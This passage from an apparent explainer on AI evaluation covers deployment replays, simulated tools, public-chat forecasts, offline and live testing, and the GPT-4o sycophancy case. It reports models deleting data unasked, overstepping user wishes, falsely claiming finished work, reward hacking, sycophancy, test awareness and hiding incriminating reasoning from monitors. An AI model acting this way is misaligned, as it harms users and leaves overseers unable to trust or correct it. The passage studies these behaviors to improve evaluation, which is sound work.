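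Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to produce the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, with GPT-5.5 redoing the last step of work that GPT-5.4 had done. The tool simulator had four aids:

- the record of the original run, so that it could return the same result for the same call
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
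- a searchable collection of tool calls and responses from other tasks
- read-only access to network services

In a test of realism, a judge model saw the real and the simulated ending of a task, in random order, and had to say which was real. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

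A simulated response can still look right and be wrong. For example, a plausible list of files may omit the one the agent needs. A second check, which addresses this better, had GPT-5.4 redo its own tasks with simulated tools, and its rates of misbehavior were close to those in the original work. But the model was likely to repeat many of its original calls, and the simulator had the true answers to those. The record of original calls helps less with a new model that works differently, and that model's behavior is also harder to predict from the old model's.

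OpenAI has since made deployment simulation a regular part of its safety reports. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, these simulations produced many of the findings that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what users wanted more often than GPT-5.5 did.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies this method to 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged serious misbehavior, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The judge mistook Astra's simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time, down from the earlier 49.5%. The judge was also a newer model, so the drop doesn't show that the simulation had become less realistic.

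### Do models recognize a replay as a test?

A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognizes that it is being tested. It may then behave better than it would with real users, which would make the results too favorable. Conventional tests are often easy to recognize because they contain exam-style questions or require a file with a name like "solution.py".

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. First, a separate copy of the model read complete conversations and classified each one as real use or a test. It classified as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones, and at least 98.9% of the runs in each conventional test.

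A monitor also searched the model's reasoning for statements that the model was in an alignment test. It found them in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of conventional alignment tests. The last measure was "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the work. Its rate was 0.12% in real conversations and 0.84% to 76% in conventional tests. On all three measures, the rates in replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones.

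These conditions were favorable because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had begun. A new model has to continue from replies it would not have written, and in coding tasks it also has to work with simulated tools. In the later test, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work. The 0.76% figure isn't a clean baseline because several models had produced the original work, but a gap this large weakens the earlier claim that replays look like real use.

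Replays still seem harder to recognize than conventional tests. When the safety group Apollo Research tried to provoke deception and sabotage in Astra, the model expressed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of runs, depending on how long it reasoned.

To check whether awareness could explain Astra's better behavior, OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed it. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But this check only catches awareness that a model puts into words. OpenAI also found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

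### Public conversations in place of private logs

Researchers outside a company rarely have access to its users' conversations, but they can instead use WildChat, a public dataset of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The users agreed to share their conversations in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Williams and colleagues had three newer models rewrite the last reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations. The resulting forecasts of misbehaviour were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing. This is useful for a rough comparison but not for choosing between two similar models.

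Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. On replayed WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to real use, although GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which wrote the original responses, could not have shown it.

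The forecasts were much worse for six behaviors connected with tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished work. Errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the other behaviors. A few extreme misses probably explain this figure, since the average error across all forms of misalignment, including these six, was only a factor of 3.6. WildChat contains mostly short chats, which give these six behaviors few chances to appear.

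Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid that reasoning from the grader, the average error for misalignment rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. For concealed uncertainty, the error roughly tripled, because the grader could no longer compare what the model wrote with its private reasoning.

WildChat can also be used to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts from 15 models made by four developers, and used an OpenAI model to flag any misbehavior. Eleven of the models also had published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long scenarios to provoke serious misbehavior. For those 11, the WildChat and Petri rankings had a correlation of 0.97.

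This agreement is surprising, since WildChat is mostly ordinary requests. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that Petri's overall score may also depend largely on ordinary failures, such as invented facts. If so, we can learn little from the agreement about rare, serious failures. The judge, an OpenAI model, may also have favored OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also made by OpenAI.

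### What a replay can't forecast

The candidate model writes only one reply in each conversation, so a replay can't show what happens when a user takes its bad advice and returns with a worse problem. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns, but they give no figures.

Detecting rare behaviors requires very large samples. With the 700,000 conversations available for GPT-5.4, a behavior that occurs once in 35,000 conversations has a 99.5% chance of appearing at least ten times, which the team assumes is enough to find it in its search. A failure that occurs once in ten million has about a 10% chance of appearing at all in a million replays. Evaluators can sample risky conversations more heavily and then reduce their weight in the estimate, but this can't help with a failure that no old conversation would provoke.

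Logs of past conversations may not cover a new model's abilities. For example, if a model is the first that can make purchases, the logs contain no purchase requests on which to test it. Usage also changes with the seasons, world events and new products. The ChatGPT forecasts leave out business accounts, traffic from other companies' software and any conversation with an attached file, so they may not hold for those uses. For these reasons, OpenAI still uses adversarial tests alongside replays.

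### Why old conversation starts mattered less here than in TurnFlow

Replacing GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.2's changed no rate by more than a factor of about 2.5, but in TurnFlow, giving a model another model's history reversed about 60% of its verdicts. These results can both be right, because the first is about changes in overall rates and the second is about changes in individual verdicts, and the cases were very different.

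OpenAI measured average rates, and the averages in TurnFlow hardly moved either. In relative terms, OpenAI's largest shift was bigger.

OpenAI's comparison also can't detect changes in individual verdicts, because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 began different conversations. The rates could be similar even if many verdicts changed, as the averages were in TurnFlow.

The studies also chose their cases differently. Chen and colleagues swapped histories only where two models had reached opposite verdicts, so a small change was likely to matter. They also wrote their scenarios so that the right answer depended on earlier turns. OpenAI instead sampled ordinary use at random. Even fabricated facts, the most common behavior it tracked in GPT-5.4, appeared in only 0.3% of replies, so most conversations would have passed with either history. Many ordinary conversations also have little history to swap. About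 two-thirds of those in the WildChat sample contained at most two user messages.

A third difference is how much the histories varied. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 probably write similar replies, while TurnFlow compared models from several companies. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) tested the effect of history quality in five long role-playing conversations. It kept the user's messages and the plot fixed but wrote good and poor versions of the character's earlier lines. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked above Gemini 2.5 Pro after the good version and below it after the poor one. Five conversations is a small sample, but the reversal suggests that old histories could distort even average scores if a new model writes very differently from its predecessor.

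A direct test would take a random sample of long conversations and compare the candidate model's last reply when the earlier replies are the older model's with its last reply when they are its own. The recorded user messages would still be a weakness. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) reports that the results of its own experiments with edited histories hold only for the recorded messages.

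## Why do deployed systems mix fixed data and interaction, and how does this bias their tests?

OpenAI forecast GPT-5.4's behavior from conversations that GPT-5.2 had helped to shape. Developers of many deployed systems similarly train and test each version on records of what earlier versions did. Most of these systems also learn from live or simulated interaction, which makes it harder to tell what a test result measures.

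### Three mixed systems

Waymo's driverless cars use a model called the Driver to plan their movements. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the Driver improves through two loops. In the inner loop, it drives in a simulator and learns from rewards given by a second model, the Critic. In the outer loop, the Critic searches recordings of real trips for poor driving. Waymo generates a better alternative for each case, adds it to the training data, and tests the retrained Driver in the simulator. A major update must also meet the twelve acceptance criteria in Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) before it reaches the road.

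Each time someone opens a Pin, an image saved on the site Pinterest, the system has to decide whether to look for shopping content. In *Deep-learning Causal Retrieval Optimization for Efficient e-commerce Distribution in Pinterest*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model for this decision on two weeks of logs. Other recommenders learn while they run. Under Thompson sampling, a common method, the system keeps a range of plausible values for each item's appeal, draws one value at random from each range, and shows the item with the highest draw. It then updates the ranges using people's responses.

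Chat assistants learn in several stages. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI updated the models in ChatGPT at the time. The company took a model already trained on large amounts of text, fine-tuned it on ideal responses from people or other models, and then trained it with reinforcement learning on its own responses.

The table shows which parts of each system learn from fixed data and which learn by acting. In an A/B test, a random group of users gets the new version, and the developer compares their behavior with that of users who keep the old one.

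| System | Parts that learn from fixed data | Parts that learn by acting | How developers test them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | The model that interprets camera images; the Driver, from corrected versions of its own mistakes | The Driver, in a simulator | Reactive simulation of the whole Driver, a safety review, then public roads |
| Recommender | Models that predict clicks, saves or purchases | The rule that chooses what to show, if it explores and updates as it runs | Held-out logs for the predictions; replay or importance weighting for the choices; then an A/B test |
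| Chat assistant | The base model and its fine-tuning on ideal responses | The same model, through rewards for responses it writes | Offline test sets, safety tests and experts' conversations with the finished model, then a small A/B test |

The learner and its test may also share parts. Waymo builds the Driver, the simulator and the Critic from one foundation model. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns that without a good Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework", but some of that risk remains when both share a foundation model. If that model is wrong about a rare kind of vehicle, the Driver may plan badly around it and the Critic may not flag the mistake. Crashes and rider complaints can still reveal such an error.

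### Why developers combine the two

*Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) notes that a live experiment may need millions of users and several weeks to detect a small effect. Developers therefore discard most candidates based on offline estimates and run live tests on the rest. Simulated interaction can require a lot of computation. *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving*, a survey of training methods, points out that a system that plans directly from sensor data needs detailed rendered images at every step. Such a system can learn the basics from recorded driving with less computation.

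Some situations are too dangerous to practice, such as Waymo's example of a vehicle that suddenly cuts across three freeway lanes. Waymo recreates such events in a reactive simulator because log replay can't show how the other cars would respond.

Useful feedback can also be scarce. Shopping made up only about 1% of the activity in Pinterest's data. Hou and colleagues raised shopping's share to about 10% by sampling more heavily from certain countries and from people and Pins with relevant interests. This gave the model more shopping examples but made its data less like ordinary traffic.

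Finally, developers want a system to improve after release. Waymo once relied mainly on recordings of human drivers, but its cars have now driven far more miles by themselves than with a human driving. The newer logs have an advantage, for the reasons DAgger illustrated, because they record situations the Driver itself creates. But if the Driver always avoids a difficult turn, the logs will never show how it would handle one.

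### How the old version shapes the new one's test

In a recommender, an item that nobody sees gets no clicks. Suppose a news site showed article A to 900 visitors, 10% of whom clicked, and article B to 100 visitors, 20% of whom clicked. The log would contain 90 clicks on A and 20 on B.

Recall, a common offline score, is the share of recorded clicks that went to items the new version would have recommended. A version that always recommends A scores 90/110, or 82%. One that always recommends B scores 18%, even though it would get twice as many clicks in live use.

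Retraining on these clicks can make the problem worse. If the next version shows A to more people, the next log will contain even fewer clicks on B. Importance weighting can correct the comparison only while B still has a known chance of appearing.

This is related to performative prediction, in which a model's predictions change the outcomes they describe. Let D(θ) be the data that would result from deploying a model with parameters θ, and let ℓ(z; θ) be the model's loss on an example z. The loss in use is

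PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

An offline test on data from an older model θ₀ instead draws z from D(θ₀), so even a perfect score on that data may not hold once the new model is deployed.

Suppose 2% of viewers click on a video when a site lists its videos at random. The site then starts ranking videos by predicted click rate, which raises the video's actual rate to 2 percentage points plus half the predicted rate. A model trained on the old data predicts 2%, but the actual rate becomes 3%. After retraining, the model predicts 3%, and the actual rate becomes 3.5%. With further retraining, both rates approach 4%. A model that predicts 4% is performatively stable, meaning that retraining it on the data it generates would not change it.

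A model can be stable without being the best one. A news site that shows only article A will never record a click on B, so nothing in its own data will lead it to switch.

### Offline scores compared with live A/B tests

Pinterest reduces this problem by setting aside a small share of traffic, where it decides by coin flip whether to look for shopping content. The log therefore contains outcomes for both choices, including ones the usual policy wouldn't have made. Hou and colleagues use this traffic to test new policies by replay, the method Yahoo used for its articles.

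Hou and colleagues compared replay with live results at six thresholds for showing shopping content. Replay predicted the change in how often the site looked for that content to within 1.1 percentage points, and the change in a related count of impressions to within 1.2 points. The close match on the first measure is almost automatic, because the threshold determines how many requests qualify. They consider replay reliable for the direction of a change in clicks, but only a guide to the trend for whole sessions.

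Replay worked less well for a policy that showed shopping content wherever the model expected it to make a difference. The policy's offline and live results often disagreed, possibly because it subtracts one noisy prediction from another. The best live version used the simpler threshold. It searched for shopping content about 40% less often and raised the number of Pins people saved by 1.1%, with no significant change in the main measure of shopping sessions.

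Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, studied which offline metrics predict sales at the German retailer OTTO. They trained one model with an adjustable balance between predicting clicks and predicting orders. Over two weeks and about 26.5 million impressions, they gave each of five random groups of users a different setting.

One metric was Recall@20, the share of clicked products that the model had placed in its top 20. A 1% increase in Recall@20 went with a 0.9% increase in the click rate but a 0.2% decrease in the conversion rate, the share of clicks that led to an order. Together, these changes imply about 0.7% more orders per impression. But a developer who used Recall@20 to predict the conversion rate would have chosen the wrong setting.

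Wilm and Normann also proposed order density, the share of clicked products in the top 20 that people then ordered. It predicted the conversion rate in the expected direction. But moving the balance toward clicks raised one metric and lowered the other, so this result isn't independent confirmation. Although the experiment covered millions of impressions, it compared only five settings of one model, so the relationship might not hold for a different model.

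Language-model agents can now search for improvements to a recommender, which increases the number of offline tests much faster than the number of live ones. *AutoLR* (2026) describes such a system at DASHEN, a gaming community app. The system completed 1,586 offline evaluations, and all nine of its reported live launches improved at least one main measure of use. These results show that the system can find useful changes. They don't show how well the offline score predicts live results, because engineers chose which candidates to test live and the records don't link each launch to its offline score. The measures also differ. The offline score combines clicks and watch time, while the live tests measure outcomes such as total time spent on content.

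AutoLR has another problem, which its developers call the "KEEP ratchet". A change that beats a threshold in one offline run can become part of the baseline for all later experiments, so a lucky result can distort every comparison that follows. If random variation between runs had a standard deviation of 0.0006, about 5% of useless changes would beat a threshold of 0.001. AutoLR kept 3.8% of its candidates for one feed and 5.0% for another, so even modest noise could account for many of them. The exact number is unknown because AutoLR's noise calibration was switched off.

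*Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) reports on a similar system and does measure this noise. Its offline score is AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Of 636 model changes, 560 beat the original baseline. But many of them built on earlier changes that had already beaten it, so they could score above the baseline without adding any improvement of their own. In the largest setting, only 7 of 77 follow-up experiments beat every earlier model they were built on.

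Noise matters more in the setting where gains were hardest to find. The best of 47 changes there raised AUC by 0.0018, while repeated runs of the same model had a standard deviation of 0.0011. If none of the changes had any effect, the best would still be expected to gain about 0.0024 by chance, so the reported gain alone is not evidence of an improvement. The evidence is much stronger in the largest setting, where the best gain was 0.0237 and the standard deviation was 0.0022.

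AgentX's five most recent launch reviews all reported live gains, such as a 10–15% improvement in acquiring customers, but they don't show how many other candidates failed. In one case, a change raised AUC from 0.774 to 0.779, and a business review then showed that the model predicted too many positive outcomes in live use. AUC can't detect this because it depends only on the order of the predictions, so doubling all of them would leave it unchanged.

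Sometimes an offline test doesn't measure whether a system helps its users. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) used a language model to check short explanations of why a service recommended a title. Good scores showed that the explanations met the company's standards, but not that viewers benefited from having them. A five-week A/B test with tens of millions of members found small gains, including a 0.3% relative increase in sessions where people found something to play.

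A/B tests can also choose the wrong version. *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (2026) found that they can do so more often than offline evaluation, even though their separate estimates are more accurate. The reason is that an A/B test shows the two versions to different people, while an offline test can score both on the same data. The variance of the estimated difference is

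Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

If two independent live estimates each have a standard error of 1 point, their difference has a standard error of 1.4 points. If two offline estimates each have a standard error of 2 points but their errors have a correlation of 0.9, their difference has a standard error of 0.9 points. Shared data can cancel random errors, but it won't correct the bias in a log that favors the old version's choices.

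### Why data from a learning policy has a downward bias

A policy that learns while it collects data adds another bias. Suppose two options each succeed half the time. A system tries each one once, then retries whichever did better, choosing at random if they tied. The table tracks one of the options, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

| Its first result | The other's first result | Probability | Its expected recorded average |
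|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/4 | Tried again: (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/4 | Not tried again: 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 | Tried again half the time: (0.75 + 1)/2 = 0.875 |
| 0 | 0 | 1/4 | Tried again half the time: (0.25 + 0)/2 = 0.125 |

The expected average is

(0.75 + 0 + 0.875 + 0.125)/4 = 0.4375,

rather than the true 0.5. The same is true of the other option. An option that starts well tends to get another trial, which on average brings its record back toward 0.5. One that starts badly often gets no second chance, so its low average remains. The success rate across all three trials is still 0.5 on average, because the total number of trials doesn't depend on the results.

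In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved that this bias occurs in learning methods that meet two conditions. A better record for an option must never make the system less likely to try it again, and the results of an option the system doesn't choose must not affect which of the others it picks. Many common learning methods, including Thompson sampling, meet both conditions.

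The bias can also distort comparisons. In the three-trial example, the average recorded for an option with true success rate μ has a bias of −μ(1 − μ)/4. An option that succeeds 90% of the time would have an expected average of 87.75%, and one that succeeds 50% of the time would have an expected average of 43.75%. The expected gap between them would be 44 percentage points instead of 40.

### Correcting for the choices

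The usual correction is importance weighting, based on the probability that the system would choose that option at that moment. This can't correct the bias in the example above, where the trailing option has no chance of being chosen for the third trial. Thompson sampling gives it a chance. If the system initially considers all success rates equally likely, then after one success for the first option and one failure for the second, it picks the first with probability 5/6 and the second with probability 1/6.

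In the corrected estimate for an option, the third trial contributes its result divided by the probability of choosing that option, or 0 if the system chose the other one. If the system chooses an option with probability e and the option's true success rate is 0.5, the expected contribution is e × 0.5/e = 0.5, regardless of the earlier results. Averaging this with the option's first result gives an expected value of 0.5. The ordinary average would still be too low, at about 0.458.

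The correction is unbiased but can be very noisy. If the trailing option gets the third trial and succeeds, that success counts as 6, so the estimated success rate is (0 + 6)/2, or 300%.

Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, reduce the noise in two steps. At each decision t, they calculate a doubly robust score from m̂ₜ, a prediction of the option's result based only on earlier data:

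Γₜ = m̂ₜ + (1/eₜ)(Yₜ − m̂ₜ) if chosen, and Γₜ = m̂ₜ otherwise.

Here Yₜ is the result and eₜ is the probability of the choice. They then average these scores with adaptive weights hₜ:

Q̂ = Σ hₜΓₜ / Σ hₜ.

A score is noisier when its option was less likely to be chosen. With a correct prediction of 0.5, a score's variance is 1.5 when the choice has a probability of 1/6 and 0.3 when the probability is 5/6. Setting hₜ in proportion to eₜ gives noisier scores less influence. Hadad and colleagues add constraints to this rule so that the final estimate follows a bell curve closely enough for ordinary confidence intervals to work. The weights introduce a small bias, which disappears as the data grows. They can't help if the system stops trying an option after a few attempts.

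Developers also need to know the choice probabilities, which many systems don't record. Thompson sampling never calculates them, because it draws random values and picks the option with the highest. *Counterfactual Inference under Thompson Sampling* (Jeunen, 2025) derives exact formulas for common cases, including the one that gives 5/6 above. In simulated data, estimates that used these probabilities approached the true value as the logs grew.

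A company may also want to know whether the data justify building a new policy at all. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis, 2026) estimates how much the best policy in a given class would gain over a baseline. The method repeatedly fits a policy to the data so far and tests it on the next observation, so no policy is tested on data used to choose it. It works even if the probability of some choices falls nearly as fast as 1/t, where t is the number of decisions so far. Comparable earlier methods generally required this probability to fall no faster than about 1/√t. At decision 10,000, these rates correspond to probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100.

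### What a final score hides

Many robots and other learned systems start with a policy trained on logs and improve it through interaction. A single score at the end doesn't show how much each stage contributed. Let v₀ be the return after offline training, vⱼ the return after j rounds of live training, and v_b the return of the policy that collected the logs. The total gain is

vⱼ − v_b = (v₀ − v_b) + (vⱼ − v₀).

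Suppose the logging policy scores 35. Method X reaches 40 after offline training and 70 after live training, while method Y reaches 65 and then 70. The final scores are equal, but most of X's gain comes from interaction. Y is better for a hospital or factory that can't allow much live training, and it would also make fewer mistakes during that training.

Live interaction is harder to account for when a system must also choose which policy to improve. *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts with several policies trained on the same logs and uses one limited budget of live interaction to both test and improve them. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) forecasts how quickly each policy will improve, trains the most promising one for another round, and tests it again. It returns the policy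 with the highest estimated value.

The chosen policy's estimate will usually be too high, because selection favors policies that were lucky in testing. If ten policies all have a true value of 50 and each estimate has a standard error of 5, the highest estimate will average about 58. Estimating the chosen policy's value again from a new set of rollouts would remove this bias.

### "Offline" methods tuned on live trials

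A method that learns only from logs can still depend on live trials. Researchers often train many policies with different hyperparameters, such as learning rates, run each one in the environment, and report the best result. The environment is a simulator in most published experiments, but someone applying the method to a real robot would have to run the trials on the robot.

In *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021) measured how much a method's reported score depends on the number of policies tried. If a method produces three policies with returns of 10, 20 and 60, a developer who tries only one, chosen at random, has an expected return of 30. Trying two of them and keeping the better one raises the expected return to about 47. Trying all three guarantees a return of 60, which doubles the reported score without any change to the method.

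They applied this calculation to published results for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The table shows how the expected return of the best policy found depends on how many policies a developer can try. All the methods except behavior cloning try to improve on the recorded actions.

| Method | 1 policy | 2 policies | 4 policies | 8 policies | All policies | Number trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
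| Behavior cloning | 1,794 | 2,057 | – | – | 2,179 | 3 |
| CQL | 1,773 | 1,954 | 2,161 | 2,391 | 2,832 | 30 |
| PLAS | 1,475 | 1,833 | 2,096 | 2,316 | 2,507 | 15 |
| CRR | 1,013 | 1,339 | 1,545 | 1,636 | 1,668 | 12 |
| BREMEN | 883 | 1,148 | 1,439 | 1,691 | 1,795 | 12 |

A paper that reported only the best policies would make CQL look clearly best. But a developer who could run at most four trials would do slightly better with behavior cloning, which reaches its best result in three. The ranking of CRR and BREMEN also reverses when the number of trials reaches eight. Part of CQL's lead in the best results may come from its larger search, since the original researchers trained ten times as many policies with CQL as with behavior cloning. When Kurenkov and Kolesnikov gave three methods equal searches on tasks in finance, energy and industrial control, behavior cloning was still competitive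 when trials were few.

*From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a study of how long buses should wait at stops to keep even gaps between them, still chose its settings at first by simulating policies in what it treated as the real environment. It acknowledged that this was unsafe for real use and then tested a way to choose them from historical data alone.

Choosing a policy offline may still require live trials, because the selection method may itself have settings that need tuning. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that researchers have used online trials to tune off-policy estimators, including fitted Q evaluation. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes the trials in its comparison by giving each method a fixed number of test episodes to choose a policy. Counting episodes reflects the amount of live testing better than counting policies,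 since a developer may need many episodes to measure each policy accurately.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In one well-documented case, offline and live tests both supported a bad ChatGPT release. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began withdrawing the update the next day.

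The update combined several changes, including new ways to use people's feedback, memory of past conversations, and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial in separate tests. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. In an early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's behavior:

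| Evidence | What it showed | Its weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Generally good results, including on behavior | None of the tests used to approve releases tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test | The small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it | Its measures gave too little detail about sycophancy |
| Expert testers | Some thought the model's behavior felt slightly off | They were more concerned about tone and style, and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy |

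OpenAI had to decide whether a few experts' impressions should outweigh good offline results and positive user signals. It released the update, mainly because of the user signals, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because it measured some of the same things that training had rewarded. Training used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test also measured those ratings, along with which responses users preferred and how much they used the model. If people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, training will produce more such answers and the A/B test will show an improvement. A larger test with the same measures would probably have produced the same result with a smaller margin of error.

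The ratings also covered too short a period. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI's first statement on the problem, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Someone may give a high rating to an answer that encourages a rash decision, then regret the decision weeks later.

OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and giving more weight to experts' conversations with new models. It also committed to blocking a release over concerns about behavior, even when the A/B test results are good. The case supports taking such concerns more seriously, but it doesn't show how reliable they are, because OpenAI's account omits how often its experts have felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine.

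## How can a few live trials correct many cheap ones?

A simulator can run thousands of closed-loop rollouts with the resources a real robot needs for a few, but simulated success rates are often biased. A tester who runs some of the same situations on the robot can measure the bias and subtract it from the simulated rate. The number of real trials this saves depends on how often the simulator and the robot give the same result on individual trials.

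### How well simulators rank robot policies

Physics simulators calculate movement and contact from programmed rules. A learned world model instead predicts the next camera images from earlier images and the robot's actions. The policy acts on the predicted images, so the test is closed-loop even though nothing physical moves.

Some recent simulators rank policies almost the same way real trials do. *RoboWorld* (2026) ran eight policies in a world model, and their scores correlated at 0.989 with their scores on RoboArena, where seven institutions test policies on real robots. In *MolmoSpaces* (2026), results from a physics simulator correlated at 0.96 with results from 752 real picking tasks, though the evidence for opening and closing things was weaker. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies, but its world model received each policy's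 recorded actions. This is an easier test than having the policies react to generated images, where errors can build up.

A high correlation can also depend on one very weak policy. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) studied seven RoboArena policies. Six averaged 35% to 46% progress on their tasks, and the seventh averaged 5%. Among the six, scores from a world model had a correlation of only 0.05 with real scores.

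*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven world models on 20 tasks with five policies each, using a physics simulator as the reference. The average within-task correlation between predicted and reference success rates ranged from −0.31 to 0.60 across the world models, compared with 0.94 between repeated runs of the simulator. Three of the five policies were versions of one model trained on different amounts of data, so the policies may have been harder to rank than a more varied group.

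World models also tend to predict success when a policy would fail. In an example from *MiraBench* (2026), a robot should fail to lift a milk carton, but the generated video shows it succeeding, probably because successful attempts dominated the training data. *GroundedDream* (2026) found that two world models overestimated success most for the weakest policies, which made good and bad policies look more alike.

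The same problem can hide a policy's sensitivity to its surroundings. In one task that Zhang and colleagues studied, turning a bottle by 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points. Across 60 such changes, 95% of the predictions understated the effect. However, the group had selected large effects, which left more room to understate than to overstate them.

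Even a simulator that ranks policies correctly may get their success rates wrong. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) picked the better of two policies in eight of nine comparisons, yet its success rates were off by an average of 31 percentage points.

Realistic images are not enough to prevent these errors. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyzed 324,000 short segments of simulated rollouts and found that following the robot's actions faithfully over a long run mattered more than visual realism. Speeding up a world model can also change how it ranks policies. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some world models reversed the real ranking of two policies when the models generated images in only two steps.

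### Measuring the bias with matched trials

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines many cheap predictions with a few real results. Let f(x) be the simulated result in scene x and y(x) the real one. With N simulated trials and n further scenes tested both ways, the estimated real success rate is

(1/N) Σⱼ f(xⱼ) + (1/n) Σᵢ [y(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ)].

The second average, called the rectifier, estimates the simulator's bias. The formula has the same structure as doubly robust estimation, which also takes a model's prediction and adds a correction based on real outcomes.

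Suppose a simulated robot succeeds in 65% of 2,000 scenes. The tester then runs 50 more scenes both in simulation and on the real robot. The simulated robot succeeds in 34 of them and the real one in 31, so the average difference is −3/50, or −6 percentage points. Adding this to 65% gives an estimate of 59% for the real robot. The real trials alone would give 62%. The combined estimate is lower because the simulated robot did better on these 50 scenes (68%) than on the first 2,000, which suggests that the 50 were slightly easier than average.

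If the two sets of scenes are independent, their variances add:

Var(estimate) = Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n.

When each trial either succeeds or fails, y − f is 0 if the results agree and 1 or −1 if they don't. Its average square is therefore the disagreement rate d, and

Var(y − f) = d − (p_real − p_sim)².

Suppose the true success rates are 60% on the robot and 65% in simulation. With 50 real trials alone, the standard error is √(0.60 × 0.40/50), or about 0.069. If simulation and reality disagree in 15% of matched trials, the standard error of the combined estimate is

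√[0.65 × 0.35/2,000 + (0.15 − 0.05²)/50] ≈ 0.055.

Reaching this precision without the simulator would take about 78 real trials. If simulated and real outcomes disagree in 30% of matched trials, the standard error is about 0.078, which is worse than using the 50 real trials alone. The simulator stops helping once disagreement reaches about 24%. Running more simulations barely helps, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 50 matched trials. Even with unlimited simulation, the standard error at 15% disagreement would only fall to 0.054.

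### What matching and random sampling must guarantee

The expected value of the estimate is E[f] + E[y] − E[f]. The two E[f] terms cancel only if the matched scenes and the other simulated scenes are random samples from the same population. If staff choose the 50 scenes that are easiest to set up, the bias they measure may not apply to the other 2,000. The population must also resemble the conditions in which the robot will work.

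Matching each real trial with a simulation of the same scene makes the estimate more precise. If the tester compared 50 real trials with simulations of 50 different random scenes, the estimate would still be right on average, but its standard error would be 0.097. Each pair therefore needs the same scene and the same version of the policy. Matching is harder with user simulators because a tester can give a real person and a simulated one the same task but can't match their temperaments.

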